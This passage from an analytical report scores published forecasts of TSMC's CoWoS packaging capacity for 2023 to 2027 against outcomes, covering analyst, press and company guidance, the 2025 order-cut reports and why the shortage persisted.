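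| 21 June 2023 | 15,600–16,800, if the growth rate applies to CoWoS | TrendForce's own | 18 | 2.31 (2.08–2.56) |
| 16 August 2023 | 28,000–30,000 | JPMorgan, relayed by TrendForce | 16 | 1.29 (1.17–1.43) |
| 13 November 2023 | 35,000 | UDN News, relayed by TrendForce | 13 | 1.07 (1.00–1.14) |
| January 2024 | 32,000 | DIGITIMES, relayed by Wccftech | 11 | 1.17 (1.09–1.25) |
| Early 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | CNA, relayed by TrendForce | About 11 | 1.10 (1.00–1.21) |
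| 13 March 2024 | Over 40,000 (scored as 40,000) | MoneyDJ, relayed by TrendForce | 9 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) |
| 16 April 2024 | Nearly 40,000 (scored as 40,000) | TrendForce's own, by Kung | 8 | 0.94 (0.88–1.00) |

Six of these nine forecasts appeared under TrendForce's name, but only those of June 2023 and April 2024 are its own. Its free releases contain no revision of its own forecast before April 2024, though its paying clients may have seen one. TrendForce seems to have corrected itself within eight weeks only if the other four forecasts are counted as its own.

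The midpoint of TrendForce's implied range was 21,300 wpm below the outcome. JPMorgan's August midpoint was 12,800 wpm higher than TrendForce's, which closed 60% of that gap, and the November report closed another 28%. If the starting point is DIGITIMES's figure of 20,000 wpm instead, the August projection still closed about half the gap. Part of the August increase may reflect a different forecaster rather than a revised view, since JPMorgan's view in June is unknown. But news had also come out since June. TSMC (2023) told analysts on 20 July that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024.

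The error shrank unevenly as December 2024 approached. Between June and November 2023, the ratio fell from about 2.3 to 1.07, while the forecast horizon shortened only from 18 months to 13. Over the next five months, the ratio changed by little more than a tenth. TSMC's customers and equipment suppliers were learning how much capacity it intended to build when the forecasts improved, so this news probably helped more than the shorter horizon. Data from a single year-end are not enough to separate the two effects or to derive a typical error for forecasts made 18 months ahead.

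Some late estimates were also far off. In the spring of 2024, TweakTown's *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* reported industry estimates of 45,000–50,000 wpm by the end of the year, which gives a ratio of about 0.8. The same article gives 50,000 for 2025. Capacity would then have tripled in 2024 and barely grown the next year, so someone may have confused the end of 2024 with the end of 2025.

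A mid-2024 investor post, LongPort's *How is Taiwan Semiconductor's advanced packaging progressing?*, gave a forecast that was too low, at 26,000–28,000, a ratio of about 1.4. It puts TSMC's capacity at the time at 15,000, the level of the previous December, so the forecast was probably out of date when it appeared. Neither figure deserves much weight, but anyone looking up CoWoS forecasts in mid-2024 could have found one nearly twice as high as another for a date about six months away.

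The good scores from March and April 2024 also call for some caution. MoneyDJ supplied both the March forecast and the 35,000–40,000 estimate that TechPowerUp repeated in October 2024, which is the range now used as the outcome, so the agreement may partly reflect shared contacts. The newspaper projection that TrendForce relayed in January 2025 gives the range some support, because it described 75,000 wpm as nearly double the 2024 level, which puts that level a little above 37,500. The concern hardly affects the June 2023 scores, since a shared source could not plausibly explain an error of a factor of two.

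### What forecasters could have known in June 2023

TSMC had said little by then. On 20 April, in TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei told analysts that a customer had called within the past two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS capacity. He added, "We are still evaluating that." On the same call, Huang expected advanced packaging revenue to fall in 2023 and then to grow only slightly faster than the company as a whole over about five years. The call gave forecasters little reason to expect rapid growth.

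The outlook had changed by 6 June, when Liu told shareholders that demand had "greatly exceeded our capacity". He also said that CoWoS capacity would double from 2022 to 2023, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. TrendForce's news site covered the meeting the next day in *TSMC Lowers Full-Year Semiconductor Growth Forecast, But Advanced Packaging Demand Outstrips Supply* (2023), two weeks before TrendForce's research arm published its forecast. The article also reported that TSMC's revenue was expected to fall by 1–6% in 2023, and its capital spending to be near $32 billion, the bottom of its planned range. These figures suggested that TSMC was being careful with money.

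Equipment orders were only partly public at the time. DIGITIMES's *TSMC updates* (2023) reported on 6 June that TSMC had placed rush orders for CoWoS machines. Chen and Ke followed on 12 June with *TSMC on track to double CoWoS capacity for AI GPU/HPC chips*. Tom's Hardware reported that suppliers were under pressure to deliver almost 30 sets of tools by mid-2024. MoneyDJ did not publish its fuller account until March 2024. It dates the first wave of orders to April 2023 and further waves to June and October.

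Packaging tools took three to six months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware, so tool orders already placed were a reasonable guide to capacity in December 2023. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC had promised Nvidia an extra 10,000 wafers during 2023, or 1,000–2,000 a month. Adding that monthly amount to the existing 8,000–9,000 gives 9,000–11,000, close to what both forecasters projected. The modifications that helped TSMC reach 15,000 were much harder to foresee.

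TSMC's equipment orders as of June 2023 were a poor guide to its capacity in December 2024, because it ordered more machines in October 2023 and again in March 2024, when it asked for delivery in the fourth quarter. Counting the machines on order in June 2023 would have given a minimum for the end of 2024, and the low forecasts look much like such a count.

TSMC had enough floor space to install more CoWoS machines if it chose to buy them. It estimated that Fab 6, the plant it opened that June, could process more than a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, across all its advanced packaging and stacking methods. That is about five times the CoWoS capacity that TrendForce's figures imply for the end of 2024. Fab 6 was at first ready only for SoIC, TSMC's die-stacking method, and CoWoS would have had to share the building with other processes. But TSMC was already moving other packaging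 work out of its Longtan site.

A forecaster could therefore have justified a higher number in June 2023, because Liu had just described a doubling within one year and a shortage that remained despite it. Another doubling from TrendForce's 12,000 wpm would have given 24,000 wpm for the end of 2024 and an outcome ratio of about 1.6, compared with 2.3 for growth of 30–40%. DIGITIMES had already published a figure between those two forecasts, 20,000 wpm.

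Forecasting the reported level instead of 24,000 required information that was not available in June. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that in September Liu described a sudden threefold increase in CoWoS demand, which he expected TSMC to meet in about a year and a half. Tripling that month's capacity of 12,000 wpm would give 36,000 wpm by early 2025. Liu did not say what base he was using, so this match with the outcome may be partly luck.

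## Forecasts of CoWoS capacity for 2025, 2026 and 2027

By the spring of 2024, forecasters had roughly caught up with TSMC's expansion and expected its CoWoS capacity to reach about 40,000 wafers per month (wpm) by the end of that year. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were much more accurate than their first ones for 2024, though some were too high and others too low. Forecasts for the end of 2026 rose, fell and rose again, ranging from 70,000 to 150,000 wpm.

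### The end of 2025

In August 2024, TSMC had just bought a factory in southern Taiwan from Innolux, a display-panel maker. Chen and Shen's DIGITIMES article, *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*, cited industry sources who expected the site to help TSMC reach a CoWoS capacity of 60,000 wafers per month in 2025 and 70,000–80,000 in 2026. That month, DIGITIMES's own research arm, DIGITIMES Research, forecast over 65,000 by the fourth quarter of 2025.

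The estimates jumped that autumn. On 21 October, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) relayed a forecast of 80,000 from MoneyDJ. On 1 November, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS monthly capacity to reach 65,000 wafers next year* (2024) reported that Citi expected 90,000–100,000. The same article gave DIGITIMES Research's forecast for the same month, which was only 65,000.

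Later in November, Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC adjusts CoWoS capacity plans amid Trump 2.0 uncertainty* that TSMC had lowered its target for 2025 from 80,000 to 75,000. Their sources blamed political and economic uncertainty after Donald Trump's election victory.

In January 2025, TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025* (2025) forecast that CoWoS capacity would double that year. SemiMedia reported TrendForce's figure for TSMC as 75,000–80,000 wafers per month. TrendForce had earlier forecast growth of over 70%. If that growth is measured from its estimate of nearly 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024, the earlier forecast comes to about 68,000 or more.

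The table scores these forecasts against an outcome of 70,000 wpm. The range in brackets allows for an outcome anywhere from 65,000 to 80,000.

| Date | Forecast for end of 2025 (wpm) | Whose figure | Full months ahead | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 60,000 | Industry sources, relayed by Chen and Shen | 16 | 1.17 (1.08–1.33) |
| August 2024 | Over 65,000 (scored as 65,000) | DIGITIMES Research's own | 16 | 1.08 (1.00–1.23) |
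| 21 October 2024 | 80,000 | MoneyDJ, relayed by TrendForce | 14 | 0.88 (0.81–1.00) |
| 1 November 2024 | 90,000–100,000 | Citi, relayed by SemiMedia | 13 | 0.74 (0.65–0.89) |
| November 2024 | 75,000 | Industry sources, relayed by Chen and Chen | 13 | 0.93 (0.87–1.07) |
| January 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | TrendForce's own, relayed by SemiMedia | 11 | 0.90 (0.81–1.07) |

The forecast of 60,000 was too low and Citi's was too high for any outcome within that range. Whether the other four were too high, too low or exactly right depends on the outcome. For example, MoneyDJ's 80,000 would be 14% too high against the central outcome, but exactly right if capacity reached 80,000.

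The geometric mean of the six ratios also depends on actual capacity. It is 0.94 if capacity was 70,000, which would mean forecasters slightly overestimated supply, and 1.07 if capacity was 80,000, which would mean they underestimated it. The 2025 data therefore don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average, but they do rule out another error of a factor of two.

Citi's forecast for the whole of 2025 was more accurate than its forecast for December. It thought TSMC's capacity for the year could reach 700,000 wafers, and Epoch AI's figures imply 645,000, a ratio of 0.92. The two Citi forecasts are consistent only if most of the new capacity was to arrive late in the year. Linear growth from 35,000 wpm, the middle of Citi's range for late 2024, to 95,000 wpm would have given 780,000 wafers.

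### The order-cut reports of early 2025

TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (15 January 2025) collected Taiwanese newspaper reports that TSMC's biggest customers were cutting their CoWoS orders. The Commercial Times reported that AMD and Broadcom were giving up booked CoWoS-S capacity because demand was slowing. The Economic Daily News warned that Nvidia might cut its CoWoS-S orders at TSMC and UMC by as much as 80%, which would reduce TSMC's revenue by 1–2%.

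Both stories were about CoWoS-S, the variant with a full silicon interposer. Nvidia was ending production of its Hopper accelerators, which include the H100, and moving to Blackwell, which uses CoWoS-L. It could therefore cut CoWoS-S orders sharply while its total CoWoS orders held steady or rose. Morgan Stanley wrote in a note quoted by Wccftech that Nvidia had asked TSMC to convert the released capacity to CoWoS-L and that total demand was steady.

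An analyst asked TSMC about the reports on its earnings call the next day. Wei replied, "That's a rumor, I assure you" (TSMC, *Q4 FY2024 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He said that orders were still increasing and that TSMC was working hard to add capacity. Wei knew the order book, but he was also speaking to shareholders, who had reason to want a denial.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also denied a reduction. Some evidence came from outside the interested companies. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Building Two More CoWoS Facilities, Debunking Order Cut Rumors* (2025) relayed a report that TSMC planned two more CoWoS plants in southern Taiwan, at a cost of more than NT$200 billion. The local science park's administration confirmed that TSMC had applied to lease land but would not say what for.

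For several weeks, the reports alternated between increases and cuts in orders. On 24 February, TrendForce relayed a newspaper's report that orders had surged and that Nvidia would take more than 70% of TSMC's CoWoS-L capacity for 2025. A week later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s CoWoS Orders Reportedly Face Decline Concerns as Hopper Ends* (2025) relayed another newspaper's report of possible cuts, this time without an estimate of their size.

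Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who surveys Asian suppliers, estimated on 4 March 2025 that Nvidia's orders for 2025 were about 370,000 wafers and had not changed significantly since the last quarter of 2024 (Kuo, 2025, *I conducted an industry survey on TSMC and Nvidia*). There was a rumour that Nvidia had cut its allocation from over 400,000 wafers to 380,000. Kuo suggested that the figure of over 400,000 had never been real, and that some people had overestimated Nvidia's orders because they had overestimated TSMC's total capacity. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers in 2025, which is within 2% of Kuo's figure.

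A report from TrendForce's research arm, *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025), dated 14 March, instead attributes the adjustment to earlier overbooking by customers. It found that cloud companies' orders for AI servers and TSMC's expansion plans were largely unchanged.

Customers often overbook when a supplier has to ration what it sells. Suppose a chip designer needs 10,000 wafers but expects TSMC to grant only two-thirds of any request, so it asks for 15,000. Once TSMC has enough capacity to supply all 10,000, the designer cancels the other 5,000. Its orders have fallen by a third even though it still needs 10,000 wafers. TrendForce's public summary does not include how much customers had overbooked.

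Kuo and TrendForce could both be partly right, since one customer may have cut its bookings while outsiders overestimated another's. In either case, estimating capacity by adding up customers' reported bookings will tend to give too high a number. This may have inflated some forecasts from autumn 2024, but Citi's public figures come without a method, so it is unclear whether they were affected.

The episode had little effect on forecasts for the end of 2025. Kuo still forecast about 70,000 wpm for December and said TSMC's plan was unchanged. On 30 April, DIGITIMES reported in *TSMC's AI chip plans remain on track* that capacity remained within the forecast ranges. The reduction from 80,000 to 75,000 had come two months before the newspapers reported any cuts.

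A second scare followed in August 2025, with reports that TSMC was using only 60% of its CoWoS capacity. Chen and Chen, in *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*, gave two explanations from the supply chain: TSMC had expanded faster than demand, or Nvidia and others had briefly changed their production schedules. They still expected capacity of 65,000–75,000 wpm at the end of the year, but warned that new equipment orders could slow.

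Sales data make it unlikely that utilization stayed at 60% for long in 2025. Capacity in the middle of the year was about 54,000 wafers per month, based on a straight line between Epoch AI's year-end figures, and 60% of that is 32,000. The four largest designers alone used an estimated average of 46,700 wafers per month that year. Utilization could still have dipped briefly, because Epoch AI's estimates cover whole quarters and depend on assumptions about when packaging took place.

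### The end of 2026

By October 2024, higher figures had replaced the August forecast of 70,000–80,000 wpm for 2026. TrendForce relayed MoneyDJ's report that an earlier expectation of 100,000–120,000 had risen to a possible 140,000–150,000. According to MoneyDJ's sources, TSMC had already ordered machines for 2026 and was working out delivery dates with its suppliers. In November, Chen and Chen reported that the target for 2026 had fallen from 140,000 to 135,000.

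Much lower numbers were circulating by the turn of the year. SemiMedia reported 90,000–110,000 on 3 January 2025, the same range as in Nenni's post. These figures appeared before the mid-January reports of order cuts, so those reports can't have caused the drop. Part of the drop may simply reflect a difference between sources, because those behind the lower range may never have expected 140,000.

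Reports of cuts may have helped keep later forecasts low. On 15 January, TrendForce relayed a forecast of 90,000 for the end of 2026. In June, DIGITIMES projected 88,000, only 26% more than a year earlier. It attributed the slower growth to weaker orders for Nvidia's high-end accelerators, and expected American export restrictions to reduce sales to China sharply. It thought a shortage of CoWoS and similar packaging was relatively unlikely in 2026.

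That judgement about demand was wrong. CoWoS was still in short supply in September 2026, according to Chen. DIGITIMES had expected shipments of companies' own AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, to rise by more than 40% and make up for part of Nvidia's slowdown. But it did not expect demand strong enough for TSMC to nearly double its capacity again.

Forecasts had risen again by December 2025. Equipment suppliers told DIGITIMES that TSMC and its rivals were speeding up their expansion (*TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). A summary reposted by AI Gossip (2025), an account on an investor site, put TSMC's new plan at about 127,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. IDC's figure in March 2026 was almost the same, at 125,000.

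The next table gives the ratio for each forecast's midpoint if capacity this December is between 120,000 and 140,000 wpm. These ratios are provisional because that range is itself a projection, which TrendForce relayed in June 2026.

| Date | Forecast for end of 2026 (wpm) | Whose figure | Full months ahead | Ratio if the outcome is 120,000–140,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 70,000–80,000 | Industry sources, relayed by Chen and Shen | 28 | 1.60–1.87 |
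| 21 October 2024 | 140,000–150,000 | MoneyDJ, relayed by TrendForce | 26 | 0.83–0.97 |
| November 2024 | 135,000 | Industry sources, relayed by Chen and Chen | 25 | 0.89–1.04 |
| 3 January 2025 | 90,000–110,000 | Industry sources, relayed by SemiMedia | 23 | 1.20–1.40 |
| June 2025 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES' own | 18 | 1.36–1.59 |
| August 2025 | About 100,000 | Earlier estimates, relayed by Chen and Chen | 16 | 1.20–1.40 |
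| December 2025 | About 127,000 | DIGITIMES, relayed by AI Gossip | 12 | 0.94–1.10 |

If the outcome falls in that range, the forecasts made 25 or 26 months ahead will have been more accurate than those made 16 to 23 months ahead. A mid-2025 forecast for 2026 depended heavily on whether the forecaster believed the demand of late 2024 would last. Export rules and reports of order cuts gave people reasons to doubt it, and forecasting eight months later did not make up for a wrong view of demand.

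Estimates kept rising in the summer of 2026. On 1 July the Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) that the bank Mizuho had raised its 2026 forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 wpm. Mizuho expected AI to increase demand for server processors as well as accelerators. On 10 July the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 summarised a DIGITIMES report in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). According to equipment makers cited there, TSMC had first planned 110,000 wpm for the end of 2026, and the figure had now passed 130,000. They also put 2025 at 70,000, in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

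CoWoS capacity for December 2026 is still uncertain. The latest wafer estimates are 130,000–140,000, which TrendForce relayed in August, and 130,000, from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September summary of a TechNews report. DIGITIMES has a newer estimate, from 19 November, but it is for the number of accelerators in 2027, not December's capacity. As with 2025, the first figures reported as "actual" may repeat old forecasts.

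Nvidia's orders provide a rough check on the 2026 forecasts. In August, TrendForce cited a report that Nvidia had reserved 800,000–850,000 CoWoS wafers at TSMC for 2026, more than half of the year's capacity. If capacity rises in a straight line from 70,000 to 135,000 wpm during the year, the total would be 1.23 million wafers and Nvidia's share would be 65–69%, up from an estimated 58.5% in 2025. For Nvidia's share to stay at 58.5%, TSMC would need to end 2026 at about 158,000–172,000 wpm, higher than any of these forecasts.

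Other explanations are less dramatic. Nvidia's share may have grown, or TSMC may have added capacity early in the year, which would raise the year's total without raising December's rate. Nvidia may also have reserved more than it will use, as customers did before the cuts of early 2025.

### Capacity outside TSMC

In August 2024 DIGITIMES Research expected TSMC to reach 65,000 wpm by the end of 2025, and two outside packagers (OSATs), Amkor and ASE, to add 17,000 wpm together. TSMC's actual capacity was about 70,000 wpm, or 1.08 times the forecast for TSMC alone. Dividing it by the combined forecast of 82,000 wpm would give 0.85 and wrongly suggest that the forecast was too high.

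Yearly totals are even easier to misread. In June 2025 DIGITIMES forecast that global capacity for CoWoS and "CoWoS-like" packaging would reach 1.313 million wafers in 2026. Dividing by twelve gives 109,000 wpm, well above the 88,000 that it forecast for TSMC in December. But DIGITIMES counted 28% of the total as CoWoS-like, which is the OSATs' share. Removing it leaves about 945,000 wafers, or 79,000 a month, which agrees almost exactly with TSMC's average if its capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 88,000 wpm.

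Capacity outside TSMC has become more important since then. The December 2025 summary from AI Gossip put planned capacity at ASE, Amkor, UMC and other rivals at 40,000 wpm by the end of 2026, up from an earlier 26,000. By June 2026 TrendForce was relaying an estimate that OSATs would add 50,000–60,000 wpm, which with TSMC's 120,000–140,000 could bring the industry total close to 200,000. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 50,000–60,000 is the OSATs' total capacity or only the increase.

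Adding the capacity figures for TSMC and the OSATs together can count some wafers twice. TSMC may do only the first stage of CoWoS and leave the second, attaching the assembly to the substrate, to an OSAT. Such a wafer uses capacity at both companies but yields only one set of accelerators. TrendForce reported in August that TSMC also plans to outsource much more of the first stage. In that case, the OSAT's equipment adds to what TSMC can process itself, unless the estimate of TSMC's capacity already includes the outsourced work.

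### 2027 and 2028

In March 2026 the brokerage KGI raised its forecast for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wpm, because it thought TSMC would probably use part of the second phase of its AP7 plant for CoWoS (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). TSMC had planned to use that phase to expand die stacking (SoIC). KGI still expected land, trained staff, cleanrooms and building work to limit the expansion.

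KGI forecasts what TSMC can supply, because it thinks customers want far more than that. This avoids the problem of overbooking, but the forecast then depends on judging correctly how fast TSMC can build. KGI expected most of the expansion to come in the second half of 2027, so its December figure is a poor guide to how many accelerators TSMC can package that year. It estimated the extra revenue for 2027 at only about 1%.

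KGI also wrote that Nvidia and Broadcom could each receive an additional 100,000 wafers in 2027. The revision adds 15,000 wpm, which would provide only 180,000 wafers over the year even if TSMC had all of that capacity from 1 January. If the capacity arrives evenly over the second half, the total is closer to 45,000. Some of the 200,000 extra wafers must therefore come from other customers or from growth that KGI had already expected.

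Forecasts rose again in July, when Chen's report gave at least 200,000 wpm for 2027, 18% above KGI's figure from four months earlier. According to the summary from 东方财富网, equipment makers described 200,000 as a low target, and optimists hoped for 240,000–260,000 by the end of 2027. Those higher figures depended on equipment that TSMC had not yet ordered. It was still deciding how to divide the orders among suppliers, who feared they could not deliver on time.

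TrendForce's own outlook was close to 200,000 wpm. In June 2026, it expected TSMC to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, and the severe shortage to begin easing that year. TrendForce did not specify the starting point, but 60% growth from the 120,000–140,000 wpm forecast for 2026 would give 192,000–224,000 wpm.

AsiaAI.FYI says TSMC plans to reach 260,000 wpm "by 2028", which could mean the end of 2027 or the end of 2028. The earlier date matches the hopes reported in July, while the later one implies a much slower expansion. The forecast cannot be scored properly because its date is so uncertain.

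Older long-range forecasts already look too low. In February 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC’s CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) cited industry sources who expected 150,000 wpm in 2028–2029. Mizuho now expects 140,000 wpm in 2026, and every 2027 forecast above is higher than 150,000. If the 2027 forecasts are right, TSMC will pass 150,000 wpm at least a year earlier than those sources expected.

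The newest estimate, DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), published on 19 November, forecasts 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or about 22.3 million. At a 95% yield, that would take an average of 122,000 wafers a month with 16 packages to a wafer, or 196,000 with 10. It is impossible to tell whether DIGITIMES has raised or lowered its forecast of TSMC's capacity without knowing the mix of package sizes.

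### Reading a run of upward revisions

DIGITIMES and its sources raised their forecast for the end of 2026 from 88,000 wafers per month in June 2025 to about 100,000 in August, 127,000 in December and over 130,000 in July 2026. KGI and Mizuho raised their forecasts too. These changes show that people with access to suppliers came to think their earlier numbers were too low, although nobody can measure the outcome yet.

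The three rises in a row may also show that forecasters react too slowly. If a forecast uses all the available information, its next revision should be about as likely to be down as up. If the forecast keeps rising, the forecaster may be making small changes in response to news that justified a larger one. But three rises are weak evidence of this, because they would occur by chance about one time in eight even if rises and falls were equally likely.

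The banks' revisions strengthen the case less than they seem to. Demand for accelerators surged, TSMC ordered more equipment, and the same group of equipment makers told journalists and analysts about it. If five forecasters raise their numbers after TSMC changes its plans once, they are all reacting to the same event. News services are also more likely to report a new record target than an unchanged one, so the published revisions may not be typical of all analysts' forecasts.

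A run of increases does not prove that the latest forecast is still too low. Between August and November 2024, published forecasts for the end of 2025 rose from 60,000 to 80,000 and then to 90,000–100,000, but TSMC ended 2025 at about 70,000. Forecasts for the end of 2026 doubled in autumn 2024, but by the following June DIGITIMES's forecast was back down to 88,000.

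## TSMC's own guidance on CoWoS

TSMC decides how many packaging machines to buy, so it should be able to forecast its own CoWoS capacity better than anyone else. But its public guidance gives only growth from an undisclosed starting point and sometimes a date when supply might catch up with demand. Most of the growth figures were too low if TSMC meant them as forecasts, but the dates for the end of the shortage were too early.

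### Doubling in 2024 and 2025

In July 2023 JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan asked how much CoWoS capacity TSMC was adding. Wei replied that "roughly probably 2x of the capacity will be added", according to TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). Taken literally, that would triple capacity. After the call, TSMC corrected the transcript to state that CoWoS capacity would double in 2024 compared with 2023.

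The correction doesn't specify whether it compares year-end rates or full years. Doubling 14,500 wafers per month (wpm), the midpoint of the range for the end of 2023, gives 29,000 for the end of 2024. Capacity reached about 37,500, an outcome ratio of 1.29, or 1.09–1.54 using the ends of both ranges. The result for full years is similar. If capacity stayed at 8,000 wpm through June 2023 and then rose steadily to 14,500, the 2023 average was about 9,900. Doubling that gives 19,800, and the 2024 average of 26,000–29,000 was 1.3 to 1.5 times the doubled figure.

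JPMorgan's August 2023 projection has the same midpoint, 29,000 wpm. The bank may have applied TSMC's multiple to a similar starting level, in which case its forecast adds little to the company's guidance.

By the following spring, Wei expected CoWoS capacity to "probably more than double" in 2024 (TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024)). His forecast was correct but gave analysts little new information, because TrendForce had forecast 150% growth for the year two days earlier.

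In July 2024 TSMC said it expected capacity to more than double again in 2025. Doubling 37,500 wpm gives 75,000, and actual capacity at the end of 2025 was about 70,000, or 0.93 times that figure. The plausible range for actual capacity, 65,000–80,000, gives ratios of 0.87–1.07. Total annual capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1. The guidance was about right, and possibly a little too high.

### Growth rates to 2026 and 2027

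In May 2024 TSMC announced that CoWoS capacity would grow by over 60% a year to 2026. Sources differ on whether that growth starts from 2022 or 2023:

- From 2022, four years at 60% multiply capacity by 1.6⁴, or about 6.6.
- From 2023, three years at 60% multiply it by 1.6³, or about 4.1.

Converting the first multiple into wafers requires a capacity figure for 2022. Liu said in June 2023 that capacity would double between 2022 and 2023, so the 2022 level can be estimated as half the range reported for the end of 2023, which is 6,500–8,000 wpm, with a midpoint of 7,250. The target for the end of 2026 is then about 47,500 wpm if growth starts from 2022, and about 59,400 wpm if it starts from 2023.

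TSMC probably passed both levels a year early. Its 70,000 wpm at the end of 2025 would give ratios of 1.47 and 1.18 even if it added nothing in 2026. The 120,000–140,000 wpm that analysts now project for December 2026 would give ratios of 2.5–2.9 and 2.0–2.4.

TSMC's annual guidance was also hard to reconcile with the 60% rate, whatever the true wafer counts. If capacity doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, it would be four times its 2022 level. It would then need to grow by only 28% a year in 2025 and 2026 to reach 6.6 times that level, as the 60% rate implies. If the 60% rate starts from 2023, the remaining growth is 43% a year. In July 2024, two months after announcing the 2026 target, TSMC guided to another doubling in 2025, which implied more than eight times the 2022 level and more than four times the 2023 level by the end of 2025. TSMC therefore expected to reach its 2026 target, or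 come very close, a year early.

In April 2026 TSMC gave a higher rate, over 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity would grow about 10.5-fold from 2022 to 2026. If both rates start from 2022, the new rate implies 60% more capacity in 2026 than the earlier one. If the earlier rate starts from 2023 and capacity doubled that year, the difference is 28%. These comparisons assume the same growth rate every year, because TSMC gave no separate figure for 2026.

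Growth of 80% a year for five years would multiply capacity by 18.9, to about 137,000 wpm at the end of 2027. Several analysts expect TSMC to have about that much this December, and at least 200,000 wpm by the end of 2027. Reaching 200,000 would take growth of about 94% a year from 2022. TSMC's statement would still be true, but the capacity calculated from it would be too low by a factor of almost 1.5.

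The table treats each statement as if it were a forecast of exactly the stated growth. Capacity figures are year-end midpoints.

| Date | Guidance | Implied capacity (wpm) | Later figure (wpm) | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Double in 2024 | 29,000 at end of 2024 | 37,500 | 1.29 |
| April 2024 | Probably more than double in 2024 | 29,000 at end of 2024 | 37,500 | 1.29 |
| May 2024 | Over 60% a year to 2026, from 2022 | 47,500 at end of 2026 | 120,000–140,000, projected | 2.5–2.9, provisional |
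| May 2024 | The same, from 2023 | 59,400 at end of 2026 | 120,000–140,000, projected | 2.0–2.4, provisional |
| July 2024 | More than double again in 2025 | 75,000 at end of 2025 | 70,000 | 0.93 |
| April 2026 | Over 80% a year, 2022 to 2027 | 137,000 at end of 2027 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

### Forecast or floor

TSMC may have meant "over 60%" as a minimum rather than a forecast, since any growth rate above 60% would make the statement true. If TSMC ends 2026 with 120,000–140,000 wpm, capacity will have slightly more than doubled each year on average, close to the pace that Jun He described in August. The statement would then be true by a wide margin, and the ratios of 2.0 to 2.9 would reflect caution rather than error.

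The conflict with TSMC's annual guidance favours this reading. TSMC expected capacity to double in both 2024 and 2025, so 60% can't have been its best guess unless it also expected growth to nearly stop in 2026. TSMC also has reason to be careful, because customers plan products around its capacity and a missed target would hurt them more than an exceeded one.

TSMC may also have been unsure in 2024 how much it would build by 2026. The growth rates for processor wafers that it presented at its 2026 technology symposium were soon out of date. In July 2026 Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked whether they still held, recalling about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 for the newest generation, 2-nanometre, and 25% a year from 2022 to 2027 for the two generations before it. "Now is bigger," Wei replied in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). These rates don't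 cover CoWoS, but Wei's answer shows that TSMC's plans can exceed its published figures within months.

The 60% rate is therefore weak evidence that TSMC misjudged its own supply, and it should count for less than TrendForce's forecast of June 2023, which gave both an upper and a lower bound. Anyone who used the rate as a central estimate will still probably have a figure for 2026 that is too low by a factor of two or more.

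TSMC may have missed its 2025 guidance even though that guidance set only a minimum. For CoWoS capacity to "more than double again", it had to exceed 75,000 wafers per month by December.

### When the shortage would end

On TSMC's July 2023 call, Wei said he expected the CoWoS shortage to ease "somewhat" in 2024, probably towards the end of the year. In September, Liu estimated that it would take a year and a half, or until early 2025. On the April 2024 call, Wei no longer gave a date. He said supply would probably fall short that year, "but for next year, we try, we try very hard." In July 2024, he hoped supply and demand would balance in 2025 or 2026.

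Two years later, on TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell processor wafers. Hariharan asked whether TSMC's chips in general would still be in short supply at the end of 2027. Wei didn't say when the shortage would end. He said only that demand would stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

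These statements predict when supply will match demand. That has not happened yet, so their delay is a more suitable measure than an outcome ratio. If Wei's 2023 answer meant that supply would match demand by December 2024, it was already 19 months late in July 2026. The later hope was for 2025 or 2026, and packaging was still short more than halfway through 2026.

In 2023, Wei promised only that the CoWoS shortage would ease somewhat. Epoch AI's estimates show the pressure on capacity easing after early 2025, when memory became the main bottleneck. By those estimates, the easing came at most a few months later than he had promised. The shortage then returned as demand rose again, so judging his forecast only by whether CoWoS is short today would miss the period of easing.

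### Why more supply did not end the shortage

It may seem odd that TSMC built more than it had announced and still could not meet demand when it expected to. The explanation is that a date for relief combines a forecast of supply with a forecast of demand. Supply covers demand only if

*planned supply × outcome ratio for supply ≥ forecast demand × outcome ratio for demand*

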